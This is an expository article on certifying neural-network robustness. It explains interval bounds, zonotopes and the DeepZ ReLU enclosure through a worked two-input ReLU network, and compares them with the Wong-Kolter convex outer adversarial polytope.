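# Zonotope bounds and the convex outer adversarial polytope in certifying neural networks

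## What a robustness certificate proves, and why separate intervals are not enough

A robustness certificate is a proof that no small change to a particular input can alter a classifier's decision about it. Zonotope bounds and the convex outer adversarial polytope are two methods for producing such proofs for neural networks. The first came from the analysis of computer programs and the second from convex optimisation, at about the same time. In their standard forms, they compute the same number. Both methods replace the set of outputs that a network can produce with a larger, simpler set, and then check the larger one.

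### Adversarial examples

The demand for proofs goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly. The search succeeded for every network and sample studied, with changes that a person can hardly see, and the paper named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Random noise does much less harm. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits nearly unreadable but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

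A network can pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail badly when an attacker chooses the noise. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to the largely linear behaviour of networks. If every input coordinate may move by up to ε, a purely linear score can move by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With thousands of coordinates, that sum is large even when each weight is small.

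Researchers responded with defences, which other researchers then broke. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) described an arms race in which attackers had defeated many of the defence papers at one recent conference before the reviewing was over. Defences have improved a good deal since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The model classifies 93.6% of clean test images correctly, and 75.28% when AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The 75.28% is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because another attack might succeed where these four failed. A certificate gives a lower bound on the same quantity.

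### The statement to prove

Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that nobody can write down a formula for "this picture shows a dog", which is why people train networks for the job. But robustness, Bollig adds, has a precise definition, which consists of three parts.

A ReLU network alternates affine layers with rectified linear units (ReLUs). An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector. Each neuron then applies ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The input v is called the neuron's pre-activation. The last affine layer has no ReLU after it and outputs one score per class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score.

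Next comes the perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of a given input x. Unless stated otherwise, distance here means the largest change in any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), so the ball is a box:

B = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

Finally there is the margin. Let y be the true class and t a rival class, and write f for the vector of scores. The margin against t is

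mₜ(x′) = f_y(x′) − fₜ(x′)

If the margin against every rival is positive everywhere in B, every input in the ball gets the label y. A proof doesn't need the exact minimum of each margin, only a guaranteed lower bound above zero. For ten classes, a proof therefore consists of nine positive lower bounds. Bounding the margin directly works better than bounding the two scores separately, because the scores often rise and fall together. A verifier can fold the subtraction into the weights of the last layer, so it needs no extra computation.

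A certificate covers only one input, one radius and one shape of perturbation. A slightly rotated photograph, for example, will usually lie far outside a small ℓ∞ ball around the original. If the input's correct label is unknown, the same calculation can show only that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball, and that answer may be wrong. On labelled test data, researchers report the certified error, which is the share of examples not proven to be classified correctly throughout the ball. This is an upper bound on the error rate that any attack within the ball can cause.

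### Why exact answers are expensive

The ball contains too many inputs to run the network on each one. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so allowing just two values per pixel already gives 2⁷⁸⁴ images, as Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*.

If we fix whether each ReLU in a network is on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero), the whole network becomes a single affine function. We can then quickly find the smallest margin over the part of the ball where that on/off pattern holds by solving a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. The difficulty is that n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

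There is probably no general way around this. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these problems. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a misclassified input and checking it, but they hadn't shown that its coordinates could be short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is on or off, which takes one bit per ReLU, and use a linear program to check the rest. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single layer and a single output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

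Narrow networks are also hard to verify. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that deciding whether the ball contains an input with a bad output is NP-complete for ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer, if the depth may grow. A certificate proves that the ball contains no such input.

Not every instance is hard, and exact verifiers such as Reluplex, Marabou and α,β-CROWN do solve some practical instances. But in 2018 Wong and Kolter judged that exact solvers would be prohibitively difficult to scale even to the medium-sized networks in their experiments, and would take too much computation to run during training.

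Bounds that are quick to compute can reduce the number of on/off choices a verifier has to consider. Suppose a pre-activation has a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u that hold over the whole ball. If ℓ ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and acts as the identity. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and outputs zero. In either case the ReLU is called stable, and a verifier can replace it exactly with a linear function. Only unstable ReLUs, those with ℓ < 0 < u, require an on/off choice, so the exponent in 2ⁿ is the number of unstable ReLUs. A ReLU can be unstable only because its bounds are loose, in which case tighter bounds would remove it from the count.

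### Sound but incomplete

The alternative to enumeration is to over-approximate the network's outputs. Let S be the set of outputs that the network produces on the ball, and let S′ be a larger set containing S that is easier to handle. If every point of S′ has positive margins, so does every point of S, and the network is certified as robust on the ball. If some point of S′ has a negative margin, the result is inconclusive, since that point may not be the output of any input in the ball.

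A method of this kind is sound, meaning it never certifies a false claim, but incomplete, because it fails to prove some true ones. An exact solver with unlimited time is both sound and complete. Failure to certify therefore does not show that an adversarial example exists, and the gap between certified error and the error that attacks achieve reflects both real weakness in the network and looseness in the bound. The soundness theorems also assume real-number arithmetic, while computers round. Singh and colleagues noted in 2019 that Reluplex and a well-known fast bounding method were both unsound for floating-point arithmetic.

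Calculating with over-approximations is older than neural-network verification. In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a general framework for analysing a program on whole sets of inputs at once. The simplest way to represent such sets is interval arithmetic. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) recounts that interval arithmetic is older than computer science and that scientists used it to track measurement error. Affine arithmetic refines it by writing each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms that different quantities can share. The sets described by these expressions are zonotopes. In 2018, *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues) applied these methods to neural networks. Its analyser handled convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons, and on fully connected networks of 1,200 neurons or more it took minutes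 where Reluplex took hours.

Wong and Kolter came from robust optimisation, the study of optimisation problems with uncertain data. Their paper appeared in November 2017 and was presented at the ICML conference the following summer. They enclosed each unstable ReLU in a triangle, which turns the worst-case problem into a linear program, and then bounded that program without solving it. At first, Gehr and colleagues wanted to analyse existing networks, whereas Wong and Kolter needed a bound they could compute fast enough to use in training.

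### A network small enough to check by hand

One small network will serve to compare all the methods. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each ranging over [-1, 1], so the perturbation ball has its centre at the origin and radius ε = 1. The hidden layer has two pre-activations and the output adds the two ReLUs:

p1 = x1 + x2

p2 = x1 − x2

o = ReLU(p1) + ReLU(p2)

The first layer is the one Singh and colleagues used to illustrate their own verifier. Each pre-activation ranges over [-2, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable and there are four on/off patterns. That is few enough to do exactly what an exact verifier does:

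| Pattern | Inputs where it holds | Output o | Range of o |
|---|---|---|---|
| both on | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 2·x1 | [0, 2] |
| only the first on | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 + x2 | [0, 2] |
| only the second on | −x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 − x2 | [0, 2] |
| both off | −x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 0 | 0 |

The exact range of o is therefore [0, 2]. The input (1, 1) reaches the top and (-1, 0) the bottom. (The four rows also condense into one formula, o = x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|).)

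The claims that o is at most 2.5 and that o is at least -0.5 are both true, and each can be restated as a claim about a classifier's margin. For the first, let the true class always score 2.5 and its rival score o. The margin is 2.5 − o, and its exact minimum is 0.5. For the second, let the true class score o and the rival always score -0.5. The margin is o + 0.5, and its exact minimum is also 0.5. Since both claims hold by the same margin, a method that proves only one of them fails on the other because of its own approximations.

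Interval arithmetic is the obvious thing to try first. It keeps one lower and one upper bound per neuron and pushes them forward through the network. To add two quantities, add their lower bounds and add their upper bounds. To multiply by a negative weight, multiply both bounds and swap them. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to an interval just means applying it to the two ends. For the example this gives

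p1: [-1, 1] + [-1, 1] = [-2, 2]

p2: [-1, 1] − [-1, 1] = [-2, 2]

ReLU(p1) and ReLU(p2): [0, 2] each

o: [0, 2] + [0, 2] = [0, 4]

The intervals prove the second claim, since 0 is above -0.5. They don't prove the first, because their upper bound is 4, which lowers the guaranteed margin from the true 0.5 to -1.5.

Every interval before the last line, including those after the ReLUs, is exact for its own neuron, so the error enters only in the final addition. For o to equal 4, both pre-activations would have to equal 2 at once, but p1 = 2 forces x1 = x2 = 1, and p2 = 2 forces x1 = 1 and x2 = -1. In the plane of p1 and p2, the pairs that real inputs produce form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (-2, 0) and (0, -2). Singh, Ganvir and colleagues draw this diamond for the same layer in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. Intervals replace the diamond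 with the full square around it, which has twice the area. The lower bound happens to be exact here because some inputs switch off both ReLUs together.

Albarghouthi gives a more extreme example, a network that computes x − x. Its output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic returns [-1, 1]. Intervals are called "non-relational" because they bound each quantity separately, without representing how one depends on another.

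The same fault appears in consecutive affine layers. If r is the vector of interval radii, a layer with weight matrix W turns it into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This is exact for each neuron separately. Two layers give |W₂||W₁|r, whereas the exact radius is |W₂W₁|r. Only the exact radius accounts for cancellation between positive and negative weights. Without its ReLUs, the example network would compute p1 + p2 = 2·x1, which has a true radius of 2, but intervals give 4.

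The error from using separate intervals compounds with depth. Suppose we stack copies of the example's first layer with no ReLUs in between. Applying the layer twice doubles both inputs, so the true radius doubles every two layers, while the interval radius quadruples. After twenty layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. Real networks have ReLUs and less regular weights, but intervals lose precision there too. When Gehr and colleagues ran their analyser with intervals and then with zonotopes, it proved substantially more robustness properties with zonotopes.

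Intervals remain attractive because they take little more computation than running the network twice, and training can adapt a network to suit them. For a network not trained that way, the two ranges alone cannot prove the first claim. If we know only that p1 and p2 each lie in [-2, 2], the lowest valid upper bound on o is 4, because two unrelated pre-activations with those ranges could reach it. Any proof that o stays below 2.5 must use the fact that p1 and p2 depend on the same inputs.

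## How a zonotope carries correlations through affine layers

Affine arithmetic tracks how each computed quantity depends on the inputs, information that interval arithmetic discards. Comba and Stolfi introduced it in 1993 for computer graphics. In *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003) present it as a remedy for interval errors that grow over a long calculation.

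### One set, two definitions

An affine form writes a quantity v as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols:

v = c + g1·e1 + g2·e2 + … + gk·ek

The centre c and the coefficients g1 to gk are known numbers. Each noise symbol stands for one independent source of uncertainty and can take any value in [-1, 1]. (Most papers write noise symbols as ε, but here ε is the radius of the perturbation ball.) An ℓ∞ ball needs one symbol per input coordinate, so x′ᵢ = xᵢ + ε·eᵢ. If pixel values must also stay within a legal range, each pixel varies over an interval [a, b], and its affine form is (a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2)·eᵢ.

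Two quantities are correlated if they share a symbol. Stolfi and de Figueiredo give this example:

x = 20 − 4·e1 + 2·e3 + 3·e4

y = 10 − 2·e1 + e2 − e4

Taken separately, x ranges over [11, 29] and y over [6, 14]. But x reaches 29 only when e1 = -1 and e3 = e4 = 1, and then y = 11 + e2, which lies between 10 and 12. A zonotope is the set of all values that a list of affine forms can take together.

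The other definition uses a vector and a matrix. Let c be a vector with n entries, and G a matrix with n rows and k columns. The zonotope is

Z = { c + G·e : every entry of e lies in [-1, 1] }

The columns of G are the zonotope's generators. The two definitions agree because row i of c + G·e is cᵢ + Gᵢ₁·e1 + … + Gᵢₖ·ek, which is the affine form of the i-th variable. Each row of G holds the coefficients of one variable, and each column shows how one noise symbol moves all the variables. In the example, the centre is (20, 10) and the generators are (-4, -2), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (3, -1). Every row uses the same vector e. If each variable had its own noise symbols instead, the variables could move independently and the set would be a box.

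The affine forms can also hold information that the set alone does not. Goubault and Putot (2009), in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, consider a function that takes x in [-1, 1] and returns y = x + 1 if x is at least 0, and y = x − 1 otherwise. The difference y − x is always 1 or -1. The forms x = e1 and y = e1 + e2 enclose every case, and their difference is e2, which has range [-1, 1]. A different zonotope encloses the same pairs (x, y) in half the area, but its forms use two new symbols with no link to e1, so subtracting the original input from this y gives only [-3, 3]. A smaller set can therefore lead to a worse bound later if its forms lose the link to the inputs.

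### The shape of a zonotope

The vectors e fill a k-dimensional cube, and the zonotope is the image of that cube in n dimensions under the map c + G·e, which can stretch, tilt or flatten it. The zonotope is symmetric about its centre c, because reversing the sign of every noise symbol turns c + G·e into the opposite point, c − G·e.

We can also build the shape one generator at a time. Sliding the centre point back and forth along the first generator traces a line segment. Sliding that segment along the second generator sweeps out a parallelogram, and each further generator in the plane adds a pair of parallel sides, unless it is parallel to an earlier one. Stolfi and de Figueiredo's four generators thus give an octagon, with an area of 100, while the rectangle formed by the two separate ranges has an area of 144.

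Storing a zonotope as a list of corners is impractical in high dimensions. The perturbation ball around an MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners but only 784 generators, each with a single non-zero entry.

Generators can also describe attacks that change many pixels together. If an attacker can only brighten every pixel by the same amount, a single generator with the same entry for each pixel is enough. Gehr and colleagues note that boxes and line segments convert to zonotopes exactly. A Euclidean ball in two or more dimensions can only be approximated by a zonotope, because it has no flat faces.

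### Why an affine layer loses nothing

Take any point of the zonotope and apply the layer with weight matrix W and constant vector b:

W(c + G·e) + b = (W·c + b) + (W·G)·e

The right-hand side is a zonotope with centre W·c + b and generators W·G. Since the equation holds for every e, this zonotope is exactly the set of outputs the layer produces from points in the old one.

The same e appears on both sides of the equation, so a particular input and its output have the same noise values. This is a stronger property than equality between two sets. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) states exactness in this stronger form, where we can fix some of the symbols at chosen values and the result is still exact for the rest.

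*Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) notes that an affine layer usually turns a box into something that isn't a box. With zonotopes, two consecutive affine layers turn the generators G into W₂W₁G, so positive and negative weights combine first, and we take absolute values only when we compute a range.

That last step is simple. To maximise c + g1·e1 + … + gk·ek, set each symbol to 1 if its coefficient is positive and to -1 if it is negative. To minimise it, do the opposite. The range is

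[ c − Σⱼ|gⱼ| , c + Σⱼ|gⱼ| ]

Some choice of noise values reaches each end of the interval, so no narrower interval would be valid for the zonotope. The interval is exact for a box of inputs and any number of consecutive affine layers, including the stack of twenty layers from the previous section.

All this holds for real numbers, but on a computer the coefficients of W·G carry rounding errors. Rounding them outwards, as one does with intervals, is not safe, because if two variables share a noise symbol, changing one coefficient in either direction changes the correlation between them. Stolfi and de Figueiredo add up the possible rounding errors and attach the total to a new noise symbol that no other form contains. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, presents DeepZ, a zonotope-based verifier that instead stores every coefficient as a tiny interval.

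### The example up to its ReLUs

In the running example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Each row below is one affine form:

| Quantity | Centre | Coefficient of e1 | Coefficient of e2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | [-1, 1] |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | [-1, 1] |
| p1 = x1 + x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | [-2, 2] |
| p2 = x1 − x2 | 0 | 1 | -1 | [-2, 2] |
| p1 + p2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | [-2, 2] |

Zonotopes and intervals give the same ranges for p1 and p2 separately. In the sum p1 + p2, the e2 terms cancel and leave 2·e1, so the zonotope gives the exact range [-2, 2], while intervals give [-4, 4].

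Here is the diamond of pairs (p1, p2) from the previous section, inside the square that intervals allow:

```
              p2
              2
    +---------o---------+
    |       / | \       |
    |     /   |   \     |
    |   /     |     \   |
    | /       |       \ |
 -2 o---------+---------o 2  p1
    | \       |       / |
    |   \     |     /   |
    |     \   |   /     |
    |       \ | /       |
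    +---------o---------+
             -2
```

The sides of the diamond run parallel to its two generators, (1, 1) and (1, -1). Along the upper right side, e1 = 1, so p1 + p2 = 2.

Athavale and colleagues illustrate their method with the same weights, but let the inputs range over [0, 1]. The forms become p1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 and p2 = 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2, with ranges [0, 2] and [-1, 1]. The diamond is now half as wide and centred at (1, 0). Because p1 is never negative, the first ReLU is stable.

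### Subtract first, then take the range

Affine forms also make it easy to bound a margin directly. Suppose the output layer gives these scores for the true class y and a rival t:

f_y = 3 + 2·e1 + 0.5·e2, with range [0.5, 5.5]

fₜ = 1 + 2·e1 − 0.5·e2, with range [-1.5, 3.5]

The ranges overlap between 0.5 and 3.5. Judged by the ranges alone, the margin could be as low as 0.5 − 3.5 = -3, and the proof fails. Subtracting the forms first gives

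f_y − fₜ = 2 + e2, with range [1, 3]

So the true class's score, f_y, always exceeds fₜ by at least 1. No input can produce the supposed worst case, because the lowest f_y requires e1 = -1 and the highest fₜ requires e1 = 1.

If a noise symbol has the coefficient a in one score and b in the other, subtracting the scores first reduces the lower bound on their difference by |a − b|, while using separate ranges reduces it by |a| + |b|. Subtracting first is therefore never worse. If a and b have the same sign, it raises the lower bound by twice the smaller of |a| and |b|; otherwise it makes no difference. In this example, the entire gain of 4 comes from e1.

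The general rule is that the minimum of a linear function w·z + b over a zonotope is

w·c + b − Σⱼ|w·Gⱼ|

where Gⱼ is the j-th generator. Goubault and Putot prove the result behind it, and *From Points to Sets* (2026) uses the formula in this form. For a margin, w has 1 at the true class, -1 at the rival and 0 elsewhere.

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes a verifier that can turn the output zonotope into a box and compare the box with the set of safe outputs. For robustness, that conversion should come after the subtraction of the scores, because a box around the separate scores would lose the correlations that the zonotope had carried through every earlier layer.

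### Convolutions and skip connections

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image and takes a weighted sum of the pixels at each position. Before its ReLUs are applied, it is an affine layer with many repeated weights and zeros. Gehr and colleagues give the example of a 2 × 2 filter on a 4 × 4 image. The filter fits in nine positions, so the equivalent matrix has nine rows and sixteen columns, and each row holds the same four weights in different places. A verifier can apply the convolution without building this matrix, including the constant for the centre and omitting it for each generator. Neighbouring outputs depend on overlapping patches of the image, so their affine forms share symbols.

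Skip connections in residual networks add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. The two branches start from the same values, so their affine forms share symbols, and a verifier adds them coefficient by coefficient. Suppose one branch passes v = e1 along unchanged and the other multiplies it by -0.9. The sum is 0.1·e1, with the range [-0.1, 0.1]. Interval arithmetic gives [-1.9, 1.9], which is nineteen times as wide. The x − x network that Albarghouthi uses is the extreme case, in which every coefficient cancels.

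This works only if both branches use the same list of symbols in the same order. Unstable ReLUs can add symbols to one branch that the other lacks, and the verifier gives the missing ones a coefficient of zero. Symbols found on only one branch cannot cancel, so a skip connection in a real network recovers only part of the correlation. Zonotopes can still handle large networks with skip connections. Singh and colleagues used DeepZ on a residual MNIST network with 71,650 hidden units and proved 95% of the robustness properties they tried at radius 0.1, in 29 seconds on average. The network had been trained with a method designed to make such proofs succeed.

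### What the extra precision costs

A zonotope over n neurons with k noise symbols has n centre values and n·k coefficients. An affine layer multiplies the centre and each generator by its weight matrix, so a pass takes about as much work as running the network on k + 1 inputs, compared with about two inputs for intervals. An MNIST ball starts with 784 noise symbols, so a layer of 1,000 neurons has 784,000 coefficients. Computing the range of every neuron requires reading each coefficient once.

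Affine layers add no noise symbols, but each unstable ReLU normally adds one. Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ ran more slowly at larger radii because more ReLUs became unstable and added symbols.

Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, discard some correlations to reduce computation. Their version of the zonotope gives each neuron one private error term in addition to the shared symbols. To remove a shared symbol, they add its absolute coefficient in each neuron to that neuron's private term. Each neuron keeps its range but loses the correlation with other neurons that the symbol carried. Removing both symbols from p1 and p2 would turn the diamond back into the square. Controlling the amount of computation in this way let them train a provably robust ResNet-34, a residual network with 34 layers.

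### Where zonotopes stop being exact

Every zonotope has a centre of symmetry, but intersecting a zonotope with another set can produce a set without one. For example, the right half of the diamond, where p1 ≥ 0, is a triangle with corners (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, -2). Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010) point out in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* that there is in general no best zonotope enclosing an intersection. Different zonotopes are tighter in different directions. Constrained zonotopes avoid this problem by adding linear conditions on the noise symbols.

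Unions are no easier. Two separate zonotopes do not form a convex set, and the smallest convex set around them usually lacks the centre of symmetry that every zonotope has. Program analysers often need unions because they have to merge the results of the two branches of an "if" statement. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot implemented an approximate merge in Taylor1+, a zonotope module for APRON, a shared library of program-analysis methods (*The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+*, 2009). For each symbol, the merge keeps the coefficient of smaller magnitude if the two have the same sign, and drops the symbol otherwise. It then covers the remainder with a new symbol. Merging 3 + e1 + 2·e2 with 1 − 2·e1 + e2 gives 2 + e2 + 3·e3. The range is [-2, 6], exactly the union of the two original ranges, but the result no longer depends on e1.

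Their experiments show the effects of the exact affine steps and the approximate merging separately. They analysed a digital filter, a loop that repeatedly takes weighted sums of new inputs and its own past outputs. The true output stays within [-1.09, 2.75]. When they unrolled the loop into a long sequence of affine steps, the Taylor1+ bound stayed very close to the exact range. Merging the iterations to cover a loop of any length widened the bound to [-5.40, 7.07], but interval analysis found no finite bound. General convex polyhedra gave a tighter bound on this filter, [-1.30, 2.82], but on a larger one the polyhedral analysis hadn't finished after 24 hours, while Taylor1+ took half a second.

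Enclosing the starting set can also lose precision. Lemesle and colleagues say that no general algorithm turns an arbitrary set into a zonotope, and that the fallback is to draw a box around the set first. Gehr and colleagues enclose the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) in a box and in a zonotope, then apply an affine layer whose first output is 2·x1 − x2. The lowest value of this output over the four points is -1, while the zonotope gives a lower bound of -2 and the box gives -3. The affine step is exact for the zonotope, so all of its error comes from the extra points it included when it was drawn around the original four.

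A feed-forward network avoids most of these difficulties because it has no loops and an ℓ∞ ball is already a zonotope. The ReLUs still cause difficulty. In the running example, they map the diamond of pre-activations onto a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). That triangle is not a zonotope, so any zonotope that encloses it must include pairs of values that the two ReLUs never produce.

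## How a zonotope passes through a ReLU

A zonotope generally cannot fit the output of an unstable ReLU exactly, so a verifier has to choose an enclosure for it. AI2, the analyser of Gehr and colleagues, used general program-analysis tools that apply to any branching instruction. A few months later, DeepZ replaced them with an enclosure designed specifically for the ReLU, which is faster to compute and in practice tighter.

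### Splitting and joining

AI2 treats each ReLU as an "if" statement and goes through the neurons of a layer one at a time. For each neuron, it splits the zonotope into a part where the pre-activation is non-negative and a part where it is negative. It leaves the first part alone, sets the neuron to zero in the second, and then encloses both parts in a single zonotope.

The split already loses precision, because half a zonotope is usually not a zonotope. Gehr and colleagues give an example where the pre-activation is 0.5·e1 + e2 − 0.5·e3, with range [-2, 2]. They restrict e2 to [0, 1] for the non-negative part and to [-1, 0] for the negative part. The first restricted zonotope contains the whole non-negative part, but also points where the pre-activation is as low as -1. The join keeps these points, so the ReLU's output gets the range [-1, 2], and AI2 can't prove that the output is never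 negative.

In the running example, restricting the symbols achieves nothing at all. The condition p1 = e1 + e2 ≥ 0 still allows every value of e1 between -1 and 1, provided e2 is large enough, and the same goes for e2. Both parts therefore keep the full ranges. The merge rule from the previous section then has to combine e1 + e2 with 0. It drops both symbols and returns 2·e3, with range [-2, 2]. The second ReLU becomes 2·e4 in the same way, and o gets the range [-4, 4], which is worse than the interval result at the lower end and no better at the upper. (An implementation can repair some of the damage by storing a separate interval beside each affine form.)

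There is often no best join. A join is minimal if no other valid join is strictly tighter. *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (2008) gives a pair of affine forms with infinitely many minimal joins, and another pair with none. An analyser therefore has to pick a join by some rule, without knowing which one will suit the layers that follow.

Joins also take time. The join of Goubault and Putot takes time proportional to the number of variables times the number of noise symbols. One join is quick, but AI2 needs one for every unstable ReLU. For a layer of n neurons and k symbols, the total can reach about n²·k steps, as many as a dense affine layer takes. The joins also have to run one after another, because each works on the output of the last. In a convolutional layer, where most weights are zero, the joins can easily take longer than the affine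 step.

AI2 can postpone some joins by keeping a set of up to N zonotopes and merging two only when the set would exceed that limit. It merges the pair whose bounding boxes have the closest centres. On a nine-layer MNIST network with 200 neurons per layer, AI2 proved more properties with sets of up to 64 zonotopes than with single zonotopes, but it took longer.

### One parallelogram per neuron

DeepZ avoids splits and joins. For a neuron with input x and output y = ReLU(x), it replaces the bent graph between ℓ and u with a band between two parallel lines. A stable ReLU needs no band, because its output is exactly the input's affine form or zero.

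For an unstable ReLU, take any slope λ between 0 and 1 and look at the difference ReLU(x) − λx. It equals −λℓ at the left end, falls to 0 at x = 0, and rises to (1 − λ)u at the right end. The lowest valid line of slope λ is therefore y = λx, and the highest has to clear whichever end sticks out further:

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ λx + max( −λℓ , (1 − λ)u )

Together with the vertical lines at ℓ and u, these two lines form a parallelogram. Its area is its height times its width, u − ℓ. Which end decides the height depends on the slope, so there are two formulas:

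A₁(λ) = (1 − λ)·u·(u − ℓ), for λ ≤ u/(u − ℓ)

A₂(λ) = λ·(−ℓ)·(u − ℓ), for λ ≥ u/(u − ℓ)

The first area shrinks as λ grows and the second grows with it. They agree at λ = u/(u − ℓ), so that is where the area is smallest. At this slope the upper line touches the graph at both ends, and the area is −uℓ. (A slope outside the range from 0 to 1 only makes the band taller.)

The rest is bookkeeping. Write μ for half the height of the band, so that the middle of the band is the line λx + μ. The output can deviate from this line by at most μ in either direction, and a new noise symbol represents the deviation:

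y = λx + μ + μ·e_new, with λ = u/(u − ℓ) and μ = −uℓ / (2(u − ℓ))

Here x is the neuron's whole affine form. The output keeps the symbols of x, with their coefficients multiplied by λ, which preserves part of the correlation with the other neurons. A slope of 0 would reduce the output to the interval [0, u] and remove all of that correlation.

The calculation for one neuron takes time proportional to the number of symbols and doesn't change any other neuron's form, so a verifier can process all the neurons in a layer in parallel. A layer of n neurons with k symbols needs about n·k steps, whereas the joins could need n²·k.

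### The example completed

Both pre-activations in the running example have ℓ = -2 and u = 2, which gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. Each ReLU adds its own symbol:

ReLU(p1) = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3

ReLU(p2) = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e4

o = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

The zonotope bounds o within [-1, 3], while the exact range is [0, 2]. The upper bound falls from 4 under interval bounds to 3 because the terms in e2 cancel. It is still above 2.5, so the first test claim remains unproved, with a guaranteed margin of -0.5. The second claim, that o is at least -0.5, also remains unproved, with the same margin.

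Interval arithmetic proved the second claim because its lower bound was 0, which is exact. The zonotope's lower bound is worse because the lower side of each parallelogram is the line y = 0.5x, which is negative for negative x. This gives each ReLU output the range [-1, 2], although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Both methods are sound, so a verifier can run both and keep the tighter lower bound and the tighter upper bound. The result is [0, 3], which proves the second claim but not the first.

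These spurious negative values can cause more approximation error in a deeper network. Suppose the next layer applied a ReLU to o. Since o is never negative, this ReLU would be stable and leave o unchanged, and the interval bounds would show this. But the zonotope's lower bound for o is -1, so DeepZ would treat the ReLU as unstable and unnecessarily add another parallelogram and another noise symbol.

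### The smallest area is not always the best choice

Singh and colleagues prove that, among parallelogram enclosures that change only the neuron's own output, their slope gives the smallest area in the plane of that neuron's input and output. Shrinking this area does not necessarily tighten the joint set of neuron outputs passed to the next layer, or improve the single number at the end of the network on which the certificate depends.

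The example shows both. The table gives the results when both ReLUs use the same slope:

| Slope λ | Area of each parallelogram | Area of the joint set of the two ReLU outputs | Range of o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | [0, 4] |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 5.44 | [-0.4, 3.6] |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | [-1, 3] |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | [-2, 6] |

The exact joint set is a triangle of area 2. The enclosure is a square of area 4 at slope 0 and an octagon of area 7 at the DeepZ slope, so minimising each neuron's area has made the joint enclosure larger. The octagon still gives the better upper bound on o because it cuts off the corner (2, 2), where both outputs are highest.

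As the slope increases from 0 to 0.5, the range of o shifts down from [0, 4] to [-1, 3] but keeps its width of 4, so the best slope depends on the claim. A slope of 0.2 proves the second claim, which the minimal-area slope does not. No choice of slopes in this family proves the first claim, because the upper bound never drops below 3, even with a different slope for each ReLU.

One could instead minimise the volume of the whole output zonotope. Singh and colleagues reject this option because it takes too much computation, and it would also prevent each neuron from being handled separately. Their slope is a sensible default that needs no search. It is also the slope at which the zonotope's final bound equals the one from Wong and Kolter's dual network.

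### Sigmoid and tanh

Older networks often use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and tanh does the same from -1 to 1. AI2 could not handle either. DeepZ encloses both with the same kind of parallelogram as for a ReLU, but chooses the slope differently.

Let f be the activation function and f′ its derivative. For an S-shaped curve, the derivative first rises and then falls, so its smallest value between ℓ and u is at one of the two ends. DeepZ takes that value as the slope:

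λ = min( f′(ℓ), f′(u) )

The curve is then at least as steep as λ everywhere on the interval, so f(x) − λx never decreases. It is smallest at ℓ and largest at u, which means that the lower line passes through the curve's left end and the upper line through its right end. The affine form of the output is

y = λx + μ₁ + μ₂·e_new

μ₁ = ½( f(u) + f(ℓ) − λ(u + ℓ) )

μ₂ = ½( f(u) − f(ℓ) − λ(u − ℓ) )

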